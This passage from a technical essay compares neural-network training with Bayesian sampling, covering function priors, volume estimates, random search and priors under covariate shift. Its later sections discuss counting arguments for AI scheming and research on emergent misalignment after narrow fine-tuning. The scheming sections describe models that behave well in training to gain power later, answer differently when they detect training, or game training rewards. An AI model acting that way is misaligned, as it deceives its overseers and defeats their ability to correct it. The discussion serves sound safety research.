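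Their main experiment used a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLUs, 10,000 MNIST digits for training and 100 for testing. They took a million samples each from the SGD and Bayesian distributions over the roughly 10³⁰ ways to label the 100 test digits. The same few tens of labellings made up 90% of the probability in both distributions. For these labellings, the two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten, and both were many orders of magnitude above the average of 10⁻³⁰. The labellings that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

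The correlation also appeared for convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, for an LSTM that classified film reviews and for a fully connected network on measurements of the ionosphere. It held for several variants of SGD. Adding pooling to a convolutional network, which changes the parameter-function map, made the most accurate labelling more probable under both the Gaussian process and the optimiser, and the trained networks' average error fell from 2.25% to 1.96%.

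Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss, so it is not obvious why it should reach functions in proportion to their prior mass. Mingard and colleagues offer an informal explanation. Each function has a set of starting weights from which training leads to it. If the regions of parameter space that compute different functions differ in size by many orders of magnitude, functions with larger regions probably also have larger sets of starting weights. They compare this to evolution, where a search through random mutations tends to find common structures before rare ones.

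### What the optimiser adds

The optimiser's settings had smaller but not negligible effects. With Adam, a popular variant of SGD, and the usual classification loss, the fully connected network's average error on MNIST was 1.13% when each step used a batch of 32 examples, 2.20% with batches of 128 and 2.67% with batches of 512. Quadrupling the learning rate reduced the error for batches of 512 to 2.14%, and the most common labellings then had nearly the same probabilities as with batches of 128. With squared-error loss, larger batches instead gave lower errors.

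The choice of optimiser also had a small effect. Adam and Adagrad produced similar distributions over functions, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably from each other.

Mingard and colleagues therefore treat why large networks generalise at all as a separate question from how tuning improves them. Guessing gives an error of 50% on these tasks. They attribute most of the fall from 50% to about 2% to the prior and the map. Batch size alone can still change the remaining error by a factor of more than two, which may be what matters to an engineer comparing two good systems.

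Their case for the prior and the map is much weaker when the labels are unreliable. They replaced 20% of the MNIST training labels with random ones and again trained networks until they fitted every label. The trained networks had an average error of 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the Gaussian process. Almost all of the Bayesian samples (99.3%) gave a labelling that training also found, but only 24.3% of the trained networks gave a labelling that appeared in the Bayesian sample.

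This fits the informal explanation, because random labels make the posterior less concentrated, so differences in volume no longer outweigh everything else that affects the optimiser. Enlarging the clean training set from 1,000 to 20,000 digits made the correlation tighter. SGD thus resembles Bayesian sampling when the posterior strongly favours a few functions, but there is no reason to expect this otherwise.

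### What the comparison cannot show

Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian process to approximate the Bayesian network instead of sampling it. The Gaussian process matches the network exactly only at infinite width, and it leaves out feature learning. Wenzel and colleagues approximated the posterior of finite networks by sampling and found larger differences between SGD and Bayesian networks. The agreement with the Gaussian process could therefore overstate how closely SGD follows the posterior of the finite network. For the classification loss, Mingard and colleagues needed a further approximation to calculate the Bayesian probabilities, which may be why the agreement was weaker.

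Gradient descent and Bayesian sampling differ even at infinite width. The neural tangent kernel describes gradient descent with tiny steps in an infinitely wide network. In the MNIST experiment, its average error was 1.69%, close to that of the other two methods, but it favoured different functions and missed labellings that made up about a third of the SGD runs.

The test sets are small because the number of samples needed grows very quickly with the number of images. A labelling that turns up once in 100 runs on 100 images would turn up about once in 10,000 runs on 200 images, if errors on different images are independent. Small disagreements also accumulate. If SGD and the Gaussian process differ by a factor of 2 on each hundred images, always in the same direction, they differ by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, on 10,000 images. The average probability of a labelling of that many images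 is about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰, so the two would still be close in log probability, despite the large factor between them.

The Gaussian process gives extremely low probabilities to functions with many errors. Mingard and colleagues can only conjecture that SGD does the same, because these functions are too rare for anyone to observe SGD finding them.

### Replacing gradient descent with random search

Chiang and colleagues ran a more direct test, without gradient descent. They drew random weights repeatedly until a network fitted the training data, a procedure they called Guess and Check. If the network must match every label, this procedure samples exactly from the posterior, as the method of Hron and colleagues did, and it does not require infinite width. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) report in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* that these networks generalised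 about as well as those trained by gradient descent, at least on the very simple tasks that Chiang and colleagues tried.

To explain this, Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, which says that among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy much more of parameter space than those that do not. An optimiser would then find good solutions even if it did not favour them. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) also uses random search, in this case to test a theorem about randomly chosen solutions in deep linear networks, because SGD might favour particular parts of the solution set.

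Random search quickly becomes impractical as the training set grows, because the probability that a single draw fits the labels is their marginal likelihood. By the earlier estimate, the convolutional network would need around 10⁶²⁰ draws to fit 10,000 MNIST images.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, used small training sets to separate the effects of width and depth. Wider networks generalised better when trained with SGD but not when found by random search, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Deeper networks generalised worse under both methods, so they attribute the harm from depth to the architecture. They argue that Chiang and colleagues found no advantage for SGD because of how the networks were initialised and the loss was normalised in those earlier experiments.

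These experiments used at most 32 training examples and two classes. Yang and colleagues (2026) studied larger training sets with methods from molecular simulation and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In many of their models, most of the volume at low training loss belonged to networks that generalised at least as well as SGD's solutions. In one example, this advantage disappeared once the network was wide enough.

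Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tested whether the amount of data explains the disagreement. They used networks whose weights are each −1 or 1, so the volume of a region is the number of weight settings in it. Even their smallest network had 75,958 weights, which gives far too many settings to enumerate.

A random walk that flips a few weights at a time estimates how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. It always accepts a move to a combination with a lower estimate than the current one, but only sometimes accepts a move to one with a higher estimate. Each visit raises the estimate for that combination, which makes the walk less likely to return. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates reflect the true relative counts. The process then repeats with smaller increases. The longest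 calculation took 645 hours.

The counts of settings that fit the whole training set peaked sharply at one test accuracy, so random search would almost always end near it. For the smallest network, the table compares that accuracy with the accuracy reached by gradient descent that uses all the training examples at every step.

| Dataset | Training examples | Random search: accuracy | Gradient descent: accuracy | Gap (points) | Errors of random search relative to gradient descent |
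| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 times |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 times |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 times |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 times |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 times |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 times |

Pakman and colleagues found that the gap was smaller with 600 examples than with 30 for all three networks they studied. They conclude that the optimiser's bias dominates when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate.

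The last column makes this less clear. On MNIST, the accuracy gap shrinks partly because both methods are approaching 100%, while the ratio of their errors grows. The same is true of the other two networks on MNIST when trained with gradient descent. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio falls for all three networks. The results are therefore consistent with gradient descent's advantage vanishing on Fashion-MNIST but not on MNIST, and 600 examples are too few to tell where either trend leads.

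Ebtekar and colleagues cite this study and the work of Chiang and colleagues as evidence that random search generalises well. It does generalise well compared with guessing (75% accuracy against an expected 10%), but it did worse than gradient descent in every comparison that Pakman and colleagues made.

In their experiments, gradient descent on the whole training set did at least as well on average as SGD with small batches in 16 of the 18 cases, so the random choice of batches is unlikely to be the source of the optimiser's advantage over random search.

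The effect of width differed from what Peleg and Hein found. Doubling the fully connected hidden layer from 64 to 128 units improved random search by 0.8 to 2.4 points in five of six cases and left the sixth almost unchanged. Adding a convolutional layer helped in three cases and hurt in three. These differences may come from the particular networks and datasets, so neither study supports a general rule about width or depth.

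*Deep lifts* proves an error bound for random search that applies even to networks too large for anyone to run it. If a network of width w and depth d can compute the target, then a randomly chosen network of width W and depth D that fits n examples has an error of order wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. If w is 10, d is 2, W is 1,000 and D is 10, wdWD is 200,000, whereas the large network has about nine million weights. The theorem also allows for corrupted labels, but if a share ε of the labels is wrong, the bound is of order Wε. At a width of 1,000, the bound is useful only if fewer than about one label in a thousand is wrong.

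### The volume around a trained network

Another way to estimate volume starts from a network that SGD has already trained. Scherlis and Belrose move away from the trained weights in a random direction until the network's predictions have changed by a set amount. They repeat this in many directions and combine the distances to estimate the prior mass of the region within those distances, using the distribution of the initial weights as the prior.

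In a space with many dimensions, nearly all of a region's volume comes from the few directions in which it extends unusually far. With 1,000 parameters, a direction in which the region extends 10% further contributes 1.1¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴¹, times as much volume. A random sample of directions almost always misses the longest ones, so the simplest estimate of the volume is usually far too low. Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate by sampling flatter directions more often, using gradient information that the Adam optimiser already stores.

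For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability that randomly drawn starting weights would land in the region around the trained model is about one in 10^360,000,000. The region includes weights whose predictions stay within 0.01 nats of the trained model's on average. This probability is equivalent to roughly 39 bits for each of the 31 million parameters, more than the 32 bits commonly used to store one.

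The function itself may have much more prior mass than this estimate. The region contains only the settings that can be reached in a straight line from one particular setting without a large change in predictions, and the method tends to underestimate even that. P(f) also includes all other settings that compute the same function. For comparison, the code of Qiu, Finzi and colleagues described other language models in about 1 bit per parameter.

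Comparisons between regions are more useful than the absolute figures. Scherlis and Belrose found smaller regions around networks that had overfitted and generalised badly, as the volume hypothesis predicts. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) describes a similar earlier result, in which networks trained on extra examples with wrong labels ended in much smaller regions. A smaller region is not surprising, because fitting the extra labels puts more constraints on the weights, but its size shows why an optimiser would rarely end there by chance.

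However, a large volume does not guarantee good generalisation. According to *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, the volume hypothesis suggests that the solutions found with a small dataset occupy the largest regions that fit that dataset. The paper treats these solutions as counterexamples to the idea that flat minima generalise better. This is consistent with the poor accuracy of random search on 30 examples.

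Measuring a region's volume does not show that SGD reaches it with probability proportional to that volume. Scherlis and Belrose think training probably does not sample exactly from the posterior. Adding suitable noise to each step would make it do so in principle, but only after an unrealistically long time. They find it more plausible that training satisfies a weaker condition, where the chance of ending in a region is proportional to its prior mass but the distribution of weights within the region is not Bayesian.

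### Memorising first and generalising later

A network sometimes memorises its training set even though it could compute a function that generalises. A well-known example is addition modulo 97, which means adding two whole numbers below 97 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 97. A small network trained on some of the 9,409 possible sums can fit all of those while its accuracy on the others stays near chance. If training continues for much longer, its test accuracy can jump to nearly 100%, which researchers call grokking.

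The posterior depends on the data and the prior, but not on how long training lasts. The networks before and after the jump in test accuracy fit the same training sums, so if nearly all the posterior mass belongs to functions of similar test accuracy, at most one of the two networks is a typical posterior sample. The earlier network is atypical if most of the mass belongs to functions that generalise, and the later one is atypical if most of it belongs to functions that memorise.

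Weight decay complicates this argument. It corresponds to a normal prior that can be much narrower than the distribution of the starting weights. The early network could then be typical under the starting distribution, and the late network could be typical under the narrower prior. Either way, the starting distribution and the map are not enough to predict which function the network computes at a given time.

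### How far up in scale the evidence reaches

The direct comparisons cover small problems. Mingard and colleagues used up to 45,000 training examples but no more than 100 test inputs. Pakman and colleagues used at most 600 training examples and 151,862 binary weights. In the experiments that moved tanh networks from order to chaos, the Bayesian prediction matched what trained networks learn quite accurately, but only for functions of a few switches.

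The evidence for language models is indirect. Pythia 31M is tiny by current standards, and the volume estimate for it does not compare SGD with Bayesian sampling. Counting functions would not work for language models even if someone trained 10,000 of them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible sets of next-token predictions for 100 texts, so two training runs would rarely agree on all 100.

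Language models also seldom fit their training text perfectly, because the next word is often uncertain. Their posterior therefore has to weight functions by the probability they give the text, instead of excluding every function that makes a mistake. A test at that scale would need to compare average losses or predicted probabilities, and agreement on those would be weaker evidence than agreement on individual functions.

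## Choosing between functions that fit the training data equally well

If two functions agree on every training input, their posterior odds equal their prior odds, however many examples there are. Which function has the higher prior probability can matter a great deal when new inputs come from a different source than the training inputs, but it matters little when the source is the same, because functions that agree on a large sample usually agree on most other inputs from that source.

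### Pixels that are always black

The corner pixels are black (zero) in every MNIST training image, so a function that ignores them and one that responds strongly to them can agree on the whole training set. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues examined what a Bayesian network does in this situation in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021). Covariate shift means the inputs come from a new distribution while the correct label for each input stays the same.

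During training, a fully connected network multiplies every weight attached to a dead pixel by zero, so the likelihood does not depend on that weight. If the weight is independent of the others under the prior, its posterior equals its prior. The same was true of the perceptron's second weight when its only example had the second switch off.

Suppose there are 100 dead pixels whose weights have a prior standard deviation of 0.1, as in the MNIST experiments. Noise then gives each of these pixels a random value with standard deviation 3. The dead pixels therefore add a random number to the input of each first-layer unit. Across posterior samples, this number has a standard deviation of about √100 × 0.1 × 3 = 3.

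This disturbance remains after averaging over the posterior because the network is nonlinear. In a linear model, it would average out and only make the prediction more uncertain. A ReLU whose input should be −1 should output 0, but its average output is about 0.76 when the input varies around −1 with a standard deviation of 3.

Ordinary training with weight decay searches for the peak of the posterior density, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution. If the data don't constrain a weight, its MAP value is the peak of the normal prior, which is zero, so the dead pixels don't affect the MAP network's output.

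Izmailov and colleagues prove that weights keep their prior distribution along any direction in which the training inputs never vary. Dead pixels are a special case. Similarly, if two pixels always have equal values in training, the data constrain only the sum of their weights, and the difference keeps its prior distribution. In a convolutional network, the relevant directions are those in the space of the small image patches that its filters receive.

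They checked this by measuring the first-layer weights along directions ranked by how much the training images vary. In the directions with the least variation, the sampled weights had almost exactly their prior distribution, while the MAP weights were close to zero. Adding noise along the 50 least variable directions damaged the Bayesian predictions but hardly affected the MAP network. Adding noise along the 50 most variable directions affected both about equally.

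### How large the damage is

Izmailov and colleagues needed samples close to the exact posterior, since a crude approximation could have hidden the effect. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an accurate but very slow sampling method, and averaged the predictions of 90 sampled networks. The table gives accuracies for a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 units, trained on clean MNIST digits. The last column shows results for an approximation that takes less compute and treats the weights as independent in the posterior.

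| Change to the test images | MAP | Bayesian average | Independent-weights approximation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98.5% | 98.2% | 97.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 43.2% | 62.5% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.1% | 82.2% |
| Change of scale | 77.6% | 69.5% | 70.5% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 22.3% | 68.9% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 34.8% | 47.7% |
| Outlines only | 68.0% | 63.3% | 70.0% |

The Bayesian average and the MAP network were almost equally accurate on clean digits but differed widely in accuracy on noisy or brightened ones. The approximation that needs less compute did better than the more accurate one in every row except the first. The former cannot keep the prior distribution along a direction that mixes several weights, so it avoids part of the problem.

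The effect also appears in a larger network. On CIFAR-10, a Bayesian residual network was over five percentage points more accurate than its MAP counterpart on ordinary test images, but on heavily pixelated images it was 44% accurate, compared with 69% for MAP.

Small training sets cause a similar problem even when the test images haven't been deliberately altered, because a small sample varies in fewer directions. With 50 MNIST digits for training, the Bayesian network reached 53.4% accuracy and MAP reached 66.4%. With 1,000 digits, both reached about 90%.

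This is consistent with Bushnaq's bound that does not require independent data. The bound is loose here because a prior with independent normal weights puts little probability on networks that stay accurate when the corners light up.

The MAP network's advantage doesn't come from the data either. Without weight decay, SGD leaves the weights on dead pixels at their starting values, which are usually small. When Izmailov and colleagues started from larger weights, accuracy fell on most kinds of corruption.

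### A prior that ignores what never varied

Their proposed repair changes the prior on the first layer. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, the weights into each first-layer unit have the prior

w ~ N(0, αΣ + εI)

where I is the identity matrix, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive number. In a direction where the inputs never vary, the prior variance is only ε, so the weights stay close to zero with or without data. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels.

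For a convolutional network on noisy MNIST digits, this prior raised accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3%. It made little difference on brightened or foggy digits, where the corruption shifts the average pixel value. A second prior, which keeps the sum of each filter's weights small, helped with those. Neither heavier-tailed priors on individual weights nor cold posteriors solved the problem.

The new prior encodes the assumption that directions in which the training data do not vary will be irrelevant later. It also allows larger weights in directions that vary a lot, which can be the wrong ones. In Izmailov and colleagues' example of digits written on different wallpapers, the wallpaper may vary more than the digit.

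Another test used digits with ten added pixels that identified the class perfectly in the training images but not in the test images. With the new prior, the fully connected network's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 87.0%. A function can fit these training labels using either the added pixels or the digit's shape, and the covariance of the inputs gives no reason to prefer the shape.

### The counting argument for scheming

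A scheming AI would also give the same outputs as a well-behaved one throughout training. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) uses the term for a model that performs well in training largely as part of a strategy for gaining power later, for itself or other AIs. He estimated a roughly 25% chance that training by standard methods on diverse, long, real-world tasks would produce a schemer, if the model is coherently goal-directed, aware of its situation and somewhat more capable than humans.

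One of Carlsmith's arguments compares how many goals are compatible with high reward for schemers and for other models. A model that earns high reward without scheming needs fairly specific goals, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because performing well in training would serve nearly all of them. There are therefore "more" schemers among the models that earn high reward, and, other things being equal, we should expect training to select one. Carlsmith finds a looser version more convincing. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless something about training prevents it.

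Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. They consider a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million problems and 19,999 possible answers, so 19,999^99,999,008 functions fit the examples. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to the other problems, yet trained networks do generalise.

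They think both arguments go wrong by assigning equal probability to every possibility when nothing is known to favour one. This principle of indifference gives different answers depending on how one divides the possibilities. If the possibilities are "it happens" and "it doesn't", for example, any event has a probability of one half. They discuss but don't accept the philosopher Michael Huemer's proposal to apply the principle only to the variables that explain the others.

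We don't need to choose such a principle for an untrained network, because it already has a function prior, which is far from uniform. Counting functions or goals is therefore the wrong measure, as Belrose and Pope conclude.

### What the reply leaves open

A memorising function has to store its training answers, but a schemer would not, which weakens the comparison between them. Storing the 992 training answers takes about 992 × log₂ 19,999, or 14,200 bits. Under a prior in which each function's mass halves with every extra bit of description, all the memorising functions together therefore have a mass of around 2^(−14,200). A program for addition is far shorter and has far more mass. A schemer could work out the desired behaviour each time, as a well-behaved model does, so the success of networks at addition is little evidence about the odds of getting a schemer rather than a well-behaved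 model.

In the discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay, Evan Hubinger and others replied that one can count complete specifications instead of functions. Simple functions have more complete specifications, just as a wide network can reproduce a narrow one in many ways, so this count predicts that networks generalise. One commenter argues that the count still favours schemers, because "pursue whatever goal is written here" is a shorter instruction than one that also spells out helpfulness.

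A small calculation shows how this argument differs from the original count. Suppose a well-behaved design takes H bits to specify, including its goal, and a scheming design takes S bits plus 30 bits for its goal. There are 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible goals, and a schemer with any given goal has a prior mass of 2^(−S−30). The schemers' total mass is therefore 2^(−S), because the number of goals cancels out. The odds of scheming against good behaviour are 2^(H−S), so a difference of ten bits in either direction changes them by a factor of about 1,000.

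The dispute is then whether H is larger than S. The same commenter argues that a very capable model already contains the machinery for planning and deception, so a schemer needs little more. Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce a separate slot for goals. They argue that machinery able to serve any goal must keep information that is useless for the current one, and that networks usually perform better when the whole network is trained for its task. In their view, a goal is a description of patterns in a system's behaviour, so the goal cannot change while the behaviour stays the same.

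They also point out that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. This evidence is relevant, but much of it comes from untrained or small networks, and a trained language model already has to respond to small changes, such as an added "not". The commenter offers another argument against scheming, that deception takes more computation because the model must track both the truth and its story, but suspects the effect may be tiny.

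Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their objection rules out the raw count as evidence for scheming, but justifying an estimate that low would require evidence about H and S, or about whatever replaces them in a real network.

Counting arguments remain common. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes their general form, which is that there are many more Xs than Ys, so we should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. A network's prior over functions can be such a reason. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* takes this into account by combining how well a pattern of thinking does under selection in training with an implicit prior over such patterns, and it likens this combination to Bayesian updating. It also repeats the claim that there are, in some sense, vastly more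 schemers than models that directly seek success in training. A commenter on that article objected that such a count needs to be grounded in the neural network's prior.

### What one would have to measure

Among parameter settings that do equally well in training, the prior mass of each kind of behaviour determines how likely a Bayesian learner is to show it. In principle, researchers could estimate this mass by counting the outcomes of many training runs, as Mingard and colleagues did for small tasks, although the counts would also reflect the optimiser's bias. They would also need inputs on which schemers and well-behaved models act differently, and a way to tell which kind of model they are observing.

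The volume estimates of Scherlis and Belrose could help, but they depend on how the region is defined. A loss volume includes all nearby parameter settings with low loss on a dataset, while a KL volume includes only those whose predictions stay close to the original network's. The loss volume around a schemer could include well-behaved networks, because both have low training loss. The KL volume would exclude those networks only if the inputs used to measure it included some on which they behave differently from the schemer. Both volumes also cover only the neighbourhood of one network.

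Data can easily settle some choices between goals. A commenter on the essay by Belrose and Pope cites a 2023 experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which an agent trained on a video game with the coin always at the right-hand edge. The agent learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin in a few per cent of the training games corrected this, even though countless stranger functions also fitted the modified training data.

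The designers could vary the coin's position. But a schemer would give the desired answer on any input it recognised as training, so extra examples would not lower its odds unless it mistook them for real opportunities.

### Narrow and general solutions in fine-tuning

Researchers can directly study the choice between solutions in fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Language models fine-tuned on harmful examples from one narrow domain, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, often become harmful in unrelated domains too, an effect called emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before the finding was published found it highly unexpected.

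In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) investigated why a model trained on bad medical advice becomes misaligned in general instead of learning only to give bad medical advice. They fine-tuned a 48-layer chat model on 6,000 examples of such advice. It then gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

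Diluting the bad medical advice with good advice on other subjects did not teach the model to give bad advice only about medicine. When one sixth of the examples were bad medical advice, the model still became generally misaligned. The general misalignment disappeared completely only at a dilution of one to twelve, and the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

The method that worked penalised the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models' predictions on non-medical examples. With a strong enough penalty, the fine-tuned model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions. With too weak a penalty, the model could look equally narrow, but scaling up the learned change brought out general misalignment.

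The researchers compared the two solutions for three kinds of small change to layer 24. One adds a fixed vector to the layer's signals, and the other two add matrices of rank 1 or rank 32 to its weights.

| Measurement | General solution | Narrow solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest loss on the medical training data, after rescaling the change | Lower | Higher |
| Size of the change at that lowest loss | Typically smaller | Typically larger |
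| Rise in loss when noise disturbs the change | Slower | Faster |
| KL divergence from the original model's predictions | About twice as large | About half as large |
| Further training without the penalty | | Reverts to the general solution |

We can interpret these results in Bayesian terms by treating the pretrained weights θ₀ as the mean of a normal prior with density proportional to exp(−‖θ − θ₀‖²/2σ²). The smaller change to the weights then has higher prior density, and its tolerance of noise suggests that it lies in a wider region of good solutions. One of the researchers says informally that the chat model already has "strong priors" about misalignment.

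This is an interpretation, since nobody drew models from such a prior. The experiment also does not determine σ. If changes of size 1 and 1.2 fit equally well, the density odds in favour of the smaller are about 1.2 to 1 when σ is 1, and over three billion to one when σ is 0.1. Which solution the prior favours also depends on how distance is measured. The general solution is closer to the original model in parameters but further from it in predictions, so a prior based on KL divergence would favour the narrow one.

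The general solution has a lower training loss than the other solution, so the likelihood favours it as well, and prior odds alone cannot explain the outcome.

It is unclear why the general model fits better. One of the researchers suggests that a narrow model needs an internal test for whether a question is medical, and that the test's rare failures add heavily to the loss. Suppose the general model always gives the training token a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 nats. If the narrow model gives it 0.55 in 98% of cases and 0.001 in the other 2%, its average probability is higher, but so is its loss, at 0.72 nats. The researchers had not yet tested this explanation, and another commenter objected that language models recognise medical questions very reliably.

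If conditional behaviour is generally harder to learn, scheming might be less likely, because it requires behaving differently in training and afterwards. But a commenter on the work of Soligo and colleagues notes that a single general trait, such as gaming whatever training rewards, can itself produce conditional behaviour. The difficulty of learning a separate test for medical questions therefore doesn't show how hard scheming would be to learn.

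The effect may depend on details of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment by narrow fine-tuning, but found it much more brittle than earlier work suggested. A few good examples at first seemed to reverse it almost immediately. Differences in response length largely explained this recovery, and once the researchers matched the lengths, models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Comparisons of parameter size and stability could also be sensitive to such details, so repeating them on length-matched datasets would make them more convincing.
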